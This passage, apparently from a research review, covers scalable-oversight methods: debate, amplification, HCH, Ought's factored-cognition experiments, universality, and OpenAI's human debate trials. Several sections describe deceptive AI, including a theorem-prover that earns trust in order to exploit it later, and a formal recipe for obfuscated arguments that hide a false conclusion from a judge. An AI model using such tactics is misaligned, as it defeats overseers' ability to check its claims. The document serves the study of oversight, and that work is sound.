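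One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The human might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. She then has to decide how much usefulness is worth the extra cost. No outside measure defines a good answer, so she uses her own values whenever she combines answers. In a debate, she uses them when she judges the finished exchange.

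Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network. It learned nearly as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle. But a hand-written program supplied the subquestions in place of a human. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people can find good subquestions for real problems, which is where debate and amplification differ most.

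### An approximate equivalence

Irving and colleagues compare debate and amplification using two definitions of PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that we can decide by playing a game of polynomial length, and also the class that we can solve with a procedure that calls itself to polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the game and amplification to the procedure.

To count the primes from 1 to 64, a recursive procedure would halve the range, halve both halves, and continue until it had tested all 64 numbers. The debate follows a single path through the same tree, because Bob picks the half worth checking at each split. Amplification reduces the work differently, by training the AI to give the subanswers without repeating the steps below them.

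The parts of debate roughly correspond to the parts of amplification. Irving and colleagues divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that breaks questions into subquestions, and a Checker that combines the results. The Answerer corresponds to one debater and the Checker to the judge. The Questioner partly corresponds to the other debater, since both decide what to examine next. But the Questioner learns to imitate the subquestions a human would ask, while the debater learns to make whatever moves win the debate.

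A debate also produces one verdict on the whole exchange, whereas amplification gives feedback at each step. Debate uses reinforcement learning, while the simplest versions of amplification use supervised learning, in which the AI copies examples. Irving and colleagues consider all these differences adjustable. For instance, designers could train the Questioner to expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, or start the debaters off with statements written by people.

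According to Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the AI answers each one, whereas in debate they are answered by a debater trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. The judge therefore can't simply trust the debater's answers and has to rely on the opponent to challenge them.

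### When no human could find the subquestion

Debate appears to still work when no human could find the right subquestion, an advantage that bears on whether it can exceed HCH.

If a long scientific argument has one subtle flaw, a debater can search for the flaw, point to it and let the judge decide whether the objection holds. In ordinary amplification, as in HCH, a human or a model that imitates her has to think of the question that reveals the flaw. She may fail if there are too many possible questions or if the right one needs an idea she would never have. Irving made this point in a comment posted for him on LessWrong, where he also said it was too early to distinguish the methods in practice.

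The same difference affects depth. The two-round vacation debate needs only one comparison, however many destinations there are. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of options. With 1,024 destinations, that means 10 levels and 1,023 comparisons.

Debate and amplification can still both reach PSPACE because the theory doesn't limit the number of recursive calls. A recursive procedure can find any statement a debater might make by asking whether a winning statement starts with 0 or 1, then asking about the next bit, and so on. The depth of the recursion stays polynomial, but the number of calls becomes astronomical. Copies of a human could search every possible paragraph in the same way, though this doesn't look much like the careful reflection that HCH was meant to capture.

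If we exclude such blind searches, debate may reach answers that a tree of human-led questions would never find, which would put it above the reflection ceiling. Amplification can gain the same advantage if designers train the Questioner adversarially, because an AI then searches for the subquestions and the human only has to judge the results. The important choice is then whether the human or an AI does the searching. Later authors built on this difference when they distinguished strong factored cognition, where the human finds the steps herself, from weak factored cognition, where she only has to verify them.

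Irving and colleagues say that debate assumes lying is harder than *refuting* a lie in front of a human judge, while standard amplification assumes lying is harder than *questioning* a lie, when a human both asks the questions and judges the answers. Amplification has the advantage that it seems less adversarial, because the AI copies answers instead of trying to win. Irving said that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that advantage.

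### Doubts about the human judge

Irving and colleagues were not sure that people are good enough judges. Their PSPACE argument suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits debate, but nobody knew whether people are above that threshold. One concern was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Possible remedies include majority votes, training, and giving better judges more weight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

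A second concern was that an argument may depend on concepts the judge can't understand. Suppose the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first mistake, and the debate narrows to one inference. The judge might then see three agreed premises about "functors" and "adjoints" and a conclusion that follows from their form. She can check the inference without knowing what the words mean, much as she could accept that if all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, then it is a dax. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only appears logical.

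Much human reasoning doesn't have this form. People use complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and a good argument may depend on a method of reasoning that is new to the judge. A debater would first have to convince her that the method is sound, which might be impossible within a debate. If she would have accepted the method after years of study, debate could fall short of her reflective verdict as well as exceed it.

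They also worried about questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of argument. Their partial solution is for one debater to summarise all the evidence and the other to challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces combine by addition, as with the primes, but they did not know whether it works in general.

A toy model by Kovařík and Carey shows that the rules of debate matter. Each debater can reveal a fixed number of facts, all of them true, and the judge updates her beliefs perfectly. The truth wins if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, but otherwise it may not. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of three hidden coins landed heads, and each debater may reveal one coin. Whichever two coins the judge sees, she still thinks the chance is one half, so the optimal answer is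 "one half", although the true answer is yes or no. Allowing summaries would solve this case, because Alice could state how all three coins landed and let Bob challenge one.

A physics simulation is harder to check if it includes random events, because the halving method works only when each state fully determines the next. A dishonest Alice can pick a convenient outcome for each random event. Suppose she claims that 100 fair coins all came up heads. Bob can't point to an impossible toss, because any single coin may land heads. He could object that 100 heads is wildly improbable, but Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading simulation has such an obvious sign, and left open how a debate should handle those that don't.

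## 2018–2022: Whether many short thinkers can exceed one long thinker

HCH is only worth reaching if a tree of people who each think briefly can do serious intellectual work, and its definition does not guarantee that. The hypothesis that it can is called factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces for workers who each see little context. The non-profit Ought made this its main project and presented the idea to AI safety researchers in April and May 2018 (Ought, 2018). Owain Evans, a member of its board, later explained that Ought ran experiments with people to learn whether amplification, debate and similar methods were viable.

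Factored cognition divides work under harder conditions than companies do. The engineers who design an electric car's battery know that they are building a car, and they can ask the motor team what it needs. In factored cognition, each piece must be self-contained, so that someone could solve part of a physics problem without knowing that it is about physics. Each person must also do only a small share of the work. Otherwise the claim would be trivial, since a hundred people can match one person's month of work by letting one of them do it alone.

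The pieces are small because amplification trains an AI on examples of human work, and researchers can collect thousands of examples of people doing ten-minute tasks but hardly any of people doing ten-year ones.

### The case for the tree, and the case against it

A person who works full-time for a hundred years puts in about 200,000 hours. If each copy in a tree has one hour and ten subquestions, the tree's total first exceeds hers when it has six levels below the top, for 1,111,111 hours.

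The tree can also use its hours in ways that a single thinker can't. It can put one question to several copies who don't see each other's answers. If each copy is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, although voting doesn't correct mistakes that every copy shares. The tree can also search exhaustively, assigning a copy to each of ten thousand approaches when a single mathematician might try only the three that look promising.

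Defenders add that a long thinker also splits up her problems. Over a hundred years she takes up one subproblem at a time and chooses each new question based on what she has found so far. The first copy in an HCH tree does the same. On this view, even coming to understand a subject consists of small steps that other people could take.

That last claim is the doubtful one. Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who suggested one of Ought's experiments, gave the example of translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, with the internet but without translation tools. He thought that any number of copies of himself, with ten minutes each, would probably fail. The copies can send each other word lists and grammar rules, but not a feeling for which phrase sounds natural. Shlegeris admitted that the example was somewhat unfair, because the task would also take him a long time alone.

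Learning a new field raises the same difficulty. One supporter of amplification did not expect a small group of people who had never read a certain textbook to solve its hardest exercise in short turns without further tricks, such as a store of methods that had worked before or software that splits up questions automatically. If so, a tree might succeed only at a size too large to test with people.

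Handovers also lose context. An engineer who had worked on many teams said that ten people designing a device come to share much of their knowledge of it because they have to keep explaining things to each other. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and someone who has seen only the laser question won't think of it. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time.

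### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested handovers with Relay, the game Shlegeris had suggested. The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematics and a short program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. A new player took over every ten minutes until someone computed the right answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

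The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four puzzles. The 48 hours amount to only 288 turns, or about 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person might have needed that long. Most relays therefore stopped before anyone could tell whether a longer one would have succeeded.

In the longest relay, 41 players spent nearly seven hours and made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because it was so hard to find in a ten-minute turn. Elsewhere the notes grew to ten pages, and one player sometimes needed a whole turn to read them. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some spent their turns tidying up.

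Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, did not think it showed much about factored cognition, because the failures might have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software. The players were also new to this way of working. Relay is a chain in which each player inherits everything from the players before, whereas a copy in HCH sees only its own question. Ought (2018) was testing tree-shaped work separately, with software called Mosaic, and described both sets of experiments as exploratory in its end-of-year update. A tree with enough copies could have assigned one to each line of the faulty program, which would have made the mistake easy to find if some copy higher up had thought to ask for the check.

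### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought later changed the task. Its short-term workers no longer had to produce an answer, only to check one. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert:

1. An expert reads a whole review and makes a claim about it that is at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert backs the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review.
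3. A second expert adds quotations that are meant to rebut each step.
4. Judges see one step each. They estimate how likely the claim is if the subclaims are true, or how likely a subclaim is given the quotations.
5. The claim counts as true only if the judges accept every step.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments. It compared the full trees with two simpler versions.

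| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims and quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Judges who saw evidence did better than guessing and rarely accepted a false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. The figures in this table also depend on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to decide how to combine their estimates and what threshold the result had to meet. With two other settings, accuracy for the full trees was 59% and 55%. The results don't show that adding subclaims improved on quotations alone, although HCH relies on deeper trees being better.

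In one debate that the judges got wrong, an expert falsely claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The judges overlooked this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is missing. Honest debaters in the MNIST game had the same difficulty when they could not reveal a blank pixel.

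Other errors arose because the evidence was spread over the whole review. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, seemed to fit quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the reviewer mentioned that one of them was a college graduate and gave other hints that they were adults, but these were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One reviewer conveyed a favourable view of a film through a long paragraph of description, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

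The rule that one weak step defeats an argument becomes harsher as trees grow. The full trees had about four steps on average. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound four-step argument passes 66% of the time. A sound 200-step argument almost never passes, and judges would have to accept 99.8% of sound steps for it to pass 66% of the time. Repeated checks might achieve that, but only if the judges' mistakes are largely independent. Ought hoped that trees five levels deep would one day let people evaluate claims about whole collections of books, which would require judges to be much more reliable at each step.

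The study provides even less evidence about whether short-term workers could build such trees, because the people who built them had read the whole review. They were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that suited a small tree. The experiment is closer to debate, where someone else supplies the steps, than to HCH, where a human has to find them. It also differs from ordinary debate, because a debate judge usually sees the whole exchange before deciding.

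### Universality

Experiments with people can't use trees nearly as large as HCH assumes, so Christiano also approached the question through theory. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it can know whatever any given computation knows. This matters for safety because an overseer who knows everything an AI knows would also know about any plan it had to trick her.

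Most computations don't answer questions about their beliefs, so Christiano infers the beliefs from behaviour. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say it knows that 113327 is prime. We can also assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. A universal system's beliefs must be at least as good as those that any reasonable method of this kind would find.

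Christiano calls this relation epistemic dominance. Let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² stand for the estimates of two systems, and let 𝔼 stand for the estimates of someone who compares them. From her point of view, the first system dominates the second if, for every quantity *X* within fixed bounds,

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

where Φ is any simple fact about what the two systems estimate. If she learns that HCH puts the chance of rain at 70% and that another program puts it at 20%, she will say 70%. She gives the other program no extra weight because she believes that HCH has already taken account of everything useful in it.

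The definition therefore depends on who is comparing. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Some computations are enormous, so no fixed system can dominate all of them. Christiano therefore gives the system a larger budget for a more complex computation, and he is mainly interested in systems that need only slightly more power than the computation itself.

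His candidates include max-HCH and a debate between perfect debaters whose length depends on the complexity of the computation. He did not think either would be universal if the human had to handle arbitrary inputs, because some inputs would probably make people behave badly. He would restrict the inputs to a range people can handle sensibly and hope the range is still rich enough.

Christiano also sketches how HCH might learn what a program knows. Suppose a program searches for rules that correctly predict past observations, then draws conclusions from those rules. One rule might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. If HCH can see the same observations, it can calculate how probable they would be if the rules were true. It can then use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rules are probably right, and follow the program's deductions step by step.

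A program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom is harder for HCH to match. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. HCH would have to search for hypotheses that link the atoms to facts about people, and keep those that explain the facts it already has.

### Ramanujan's intuition

These sketches concern programs whose reasoning can be spelled out, while the essay *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers reasoning that seems impossible to spell out. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his ability to his family goddess. Later mathematicians have proved almost all of the results correct. If HCH is universal, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as he did. The essay accepts that explicit verbal reasoning is enough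 to verify Ramanujan's results, but finds no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led him to them.

A puzzle that Ramanujan solved shows the difference. A street has houses numbered from 1 to *n*, with *n* between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as the numbers to its right. A tree can assign a copy to each of the 451 possible streets, and one of them will report that *n* = 288 and *x* = 204. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction and then asked himself which one.

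A reply to the essay argued that this was less mysterious than it sounds. The puzzle requires *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which we can rearrange as

(2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long known how to solve with the continued fraction for √2. The approximations 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408 give the solutions for streets with 1, 8, 49 and 288 houses. According to the reply, an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge, similarly believes that Ramanujan worked out every step.

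Each line of that derivation is short enough for one copy to handle, which supports the case for the tree. But the person who sees the connection in a minute has spent hundreds or thousands of hours on such equations. The reply concluded that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate Ramanujan, which is little evidence about what a tree of ordinary people could do. They would have to replace the expert's recognition with written methods or a search through possible rearrangements, and the search could be astronomically long.

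HCH might not need to reproduce the intuition. If nearly all of the theorem-prover's earlier claims turned out to be true, HCH can reasonably believe the next one. But this track record is not reliable evidence if the prover tells the truth to earn trust and exploit it later. HCH would have to know about that plan, and it can't learn of it from the theorems.

HCH might then have to take the prover apart to understand it. Another commenter objected that this could take far more computation than running the prover, whereas Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a fixed multiple *k* of the prover's budget *N*. A more cautious version of HCH could treat any computation it can't understand within *kN* steps as problematic. That would be safer, but it would sometimes mean giving up the results of a mathematician like Ramanujan.

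Debate is easier when the only question is whether a theorem is true, because a debater can supply the proof, even one that no feasible tree of copies of the judge would have found. Universality is a stronger requirement, because an overseer must also know why the prover is offering this theorem and what else the prover knows.

### Wentworth's bureaucracy

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that everyday experience already shows that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. He called his essay a rant and warned that it was harsher than his considered opinion.

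Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that most real officials are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still perform badly because good coordination is scarce, which he thought anyone who had worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people would know. He therefore rejected the supporters' answer that HCH is different because every copy is trying to help, whereas real officials play politics. He was equally dismissive of debate, which he compared to an extremely long jury trial.

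In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants. He expects a business owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he sees no good general solution.

He also cited Relay, where, a participant had told him, players spent their turns catching up and repeating work until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Ought's account is slightly more favorable, reporting that on a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer. Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about factoring, had also predicted poor results before anyone played. Shlegeris had proposed a puzzle that he expected to solve alone in about five hours,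 and Shah guessed that a relay would take more than fifty times as long, or at least 1,500 turns. Relay's failure therefore gives little reason to favor one man's view over the other's.

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth described another danger, which would remain even if every copy meant well. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next copy passes it up, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people are most likely to repeat.

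Wei Dai, another participant, questioned whether evidence from real organisations transfers to HCH. He argued that economic theories of why organisations waste effort depend on people having different interests, while copies of one person share the same interests. Wentworth answered that it is also hard to work out whose contribution helped, even when nobody is cheating.

An example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic supports Wentworth here. The residents trusted each other to report honestly, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. Most of the negotiation stopped once they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price gave them information that goodwill had not. Dai replied that HCH has unlimited free labour, so detailed and laborious work need not be a serious problem for it.

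Shah pointed to two other differences. An organisation made of copies of one AI has to develop a good way of working only once, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to every employee. And if each copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth accepted the first point but said researchers should then be testing such ways of working on people. The second did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, but would form something like a research community and refuse to work as a bureaucracy.

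Existing organisations are good evidence that people struggle to divide unfamiliar problems and pass on what they learn, but weaker evidence about a tree that can spend 99% of its work on coordination. Wentworth's standard for success is also demanding. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but he argued that a method for aligning AI has to divide nearly every problem it meets, because one piece that people can't split may ruin the result.

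His criticism applies less to debate, where the debaters look for the steps. If he is right, HCH is a lower standard than its supporters hoped, and a debate could exceed it without producing an especially wise verdict.

### Language models as the workers

Ought also explored whether language models could do the splitting. An early attempt reached 30% accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that combine several facts. Ought's later guide for AI developers, *Factored Cognition*, describes programs called recipes that break a task into small, mostly independent pieces. People can then supervise each step of the reasoning, whereas ordinary training often checks only the final result.

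Researchers can test much larger trees with models, because one model call can replace an hour of human work. If a tree of models solved a hard problem in small, self-contained steps, that would show that the problem can be divided, which would answer part of Wentworth's challenge.

If a tree of language models solved a problem, that would not show that people could divide the problem or do the pieces. A person with an hour has to learn French or read the textbook first, while a language model may not, because it has knowledge of many fields on every call. A failure would be equally hard to interpret, since the model might have made mistakes that a person would avoid. Even a right answer would not show what a particular judge would conclude, because HCH builds its answer from her judgment at every step.

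## 2019–2020: Human debates and the arguments no debater can check

In debate, the debaters look for the steps of an argument and the human only has to check them. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether people can do this checking, with humans playing the AI debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the tests in *Writeup*. The other main researchers were Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving.

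The team compared its problem to that of a layperson who hires a physicist. If the layperson pays for answers that look good to her, she encourages lazy and incorrect ones. If some set of rules gave the physicist an incentive to be honest, the same rules might work for an AI that knows more than its supervisor.

### Physics puzzles and able judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

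The team wanted puzzles that the debaters understood well but attentive judges still got wrong. A puzzle about slinkies, the toy springs, was a problem because videos show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

In the first debates, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, and the team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour.

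The team responded by raising its standard, so that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. A small improvement over unaided judges would not have been enough, because in theory an honest debater has a systematic advantage, since it can always direct the judge to the flaw in the other side's case. Barnes and colleagues describe how their debates fell short of this standard and the repairs they attempted, but they don't report success rates.

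The most common failure was evasion. In a debate about floating ice, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also divide the problem in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they had to attack such a framework than when they could build their own case.

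### What a judge with limited patience can learn

Some of these difficulties would remain even if everyone involved reasoned perfectly. In Kovařík and Carey's toy model, which assumes perfect reasoning, the true answer is sure to win only if one debater can reveal every fact that matters. If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on *N* + 1, the winning answer can be as wrong as the scale allows.

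Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound, and the judge thinks each cable has a 50% chance of being sound. All ten are in fact sound, but each debater can reveal only seven facts. The honest debater reveals seven sound cables, while the dishonest debater reveals facts about the paint. Three cables remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, which is the optimal answer. The dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, such as a failed inspection, so that the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing the equally unlikely fix.

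The result depends on how the facts relate to each other. If each fact bears on the answer independently, the evidence adds up when we express the judge's belief as the logarithm of the odds:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + the *N* strongest facts for − the *N* strongest facts against

The order of speaking then makes no difference, and there is exactly one optimal answer. That answer can still be far from the truth, because the judge hears only part of the evidence. Suppose she starts at even odds and each debater may reveal three facts. Three facts favour "yes", each multiplying the odds of "yes" by four, and twenty favour "no", each halving them. After three facts from each side, the odds are 64/8, or 8 to 1 in favour, which makes her 89% confident in "yes". All 23 facts together would give odds of 16,384 to 1 against, so optimal play and full reflection lead to opposite verdicts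 even though every statement is true.

Dependent facts cause bigger problems. In the earlier three-coin example, the judge learned nothing from any coin until she had seen them all. If she instead believes that each coin almost certainly landed tails, every head she sees moves her from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, and the last speaker can decide the outcome. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speaking as a test. If this changes the result a lot, the debate probably tracks the truth poorly.

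They also consider a judge who can't take in a whole fact at once, so she learns only one binary digit of a fact from each statement. The resulting error is small if a few facts matter much more than the rest. Suppose each debater makes *N* statements and each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before. The error is then at most 1/2^⌊√*N*⌋ of the largest possible difference between answers, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With 25 statements per debater, that is 1/32, or about 3%.

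Debaters in this model can only list facts. In a real debate, they can also make a general claim that commits them to many details, and the opponent may challenge any of those details. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to whether debate succeeds.

### One disputed claim at a time

Barnes and colleagues built their new rules around such claims:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
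2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debater who receives an objection concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a set depth, the judge decides who won the last round. The winner of that round wins the debate.

The last round should concern something very narrow, so that the judge doesn't have to weigh two long arguments against each other. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on and look only for evidence of a lie. If judges who follow this instruction prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, optimal play is honest. But training may not reach optimal play, because both debaters may lie early in training, and judges following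 the instruction don't reliably reward the one that lies less.

The rules stopped some of the evasion but made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't cause a spill. The water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, which they don't. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater had too few characters to explain the trick, and the judge couldn't just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

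### Questioning copies that cannot communicate

The team's remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the opponent can later ask a copy of that debater, saved at that moment, what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If copies keep giving the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning, and if they give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

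A dishonest debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the second part of the claim is true but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second part is false because only 7 is left. Once a copy commits to either meaning, the honest debater knows where the error is.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team came up with substitutes. In one, a debater whose opponent gives an unexpected answer can return to the earlier round and continue from there, which requires good faith from both sides. In another, which the team had not yet tested, a teammate who has not seen the later rounds answers the same question.

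Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. The halving method behind the PSPACE theorem fails when the computer's memory is too large for the judge to read. Alice can then give only a vague description of the midpoint, which may fit exponentially many exact states, and Bob can't tell which half is wrong.

Cross-examination lets Alice commit to a record that she never writes down. Suppose the road network from the scale of complexity classes, which a short program describes, has 2¹⁰⁰ towns, and Alice claims that some route passes through every town exactly once. Bob asks one copy of Alice which town comes 7,000th on the route and another copy which comes 7,001st, and the judge runs the program to check whether a road joins the two towns. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so the only safe policy is for every copy to answer from the same fixed route.

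If no such route exists, Alice's must somewhere use a road that isn't there or visit a town twice. If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can find the error and prove it to the judge with two short answers. If the copies don't share a route, Bob can ask several of them the same question until two disagree. Debate can therefore settle problems in NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long. Complexity theorists had proved a similar result in the early 1990s for a weak checker who questions several strong provers separately. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later ranked debate with cross-examination above weak HCH by complexity class.

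The argument assumes that each debater knows how the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the debaters copies of each other. A commenter objected that two copies with opposite tasks would spend their effort on different things, as two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would.

The team also suspected that the new game has no equilibrium. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Opponents can anticipate a team that plays predictably, but teammates who choose at random fail to match. A debater under cross-examination similarly has to agree with its own copies while surprising its opponent. If they are right, optimal play may not determine an answer to some questions.

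### Obfuscated arguments

A different problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed the water must travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue for the wrong answer. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the mistake.

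In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named such cases obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has many plausible steps, only a few are flawed, and neither debater knows which. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often construct such cases on purpose.

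Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses an unrelated claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". One of these must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then uses two more uncertain claims, *B* and *C*, to divide each assertion in two. In the table, ⇒ means "if … then", and such a statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

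| The facts | The only false step of the four |
|---|---|
| *A* false, *B* true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* true, *C* true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* true, *C* false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

Each step now has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further round of division doubles the number of steps, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false. In a physics debate, the dishonest debater does the same with ordinary claims. It picks subclaims that an honest debater might make and that have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong.

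An argument can have 1,000 plausible steps, one of them false. An honest debater who knows that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step is false, has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the bad step. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. Repeatedly dividing the argument in half doesn't help, since the honest debater has to guess correctly about ten times in a row which half contains the error. To have a 90% chance of exposing the error, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

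An honest argument of 1,000 steps looks almost the same. One debater claims it contains no error, the other claims there must be one somewhere, and the step the judge examines is sound. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, one sound step should raise her confidence in it from 50% to about 50.03%.

The number of flaws matters as much as the number of steps. If a 1,000-step argument could fail only when 100 of its steps were bad, 22 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding a bad one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a bad step if the argument failed. It must be short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

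They had already changed the scoring so that debaters could express doubt. When only winning counts, a debater who says 99.99% wins 98% of the time against one who correctly says 98%. The new rule scores debaters by the logarithm of the stated probability, so the overconfident debater gains a little in those cases and loses about 260 times as much in the others. This encourages honest probabilities, but the judge would still have to check very many steps to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of error from none.

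### Whether the judge can spot the trick

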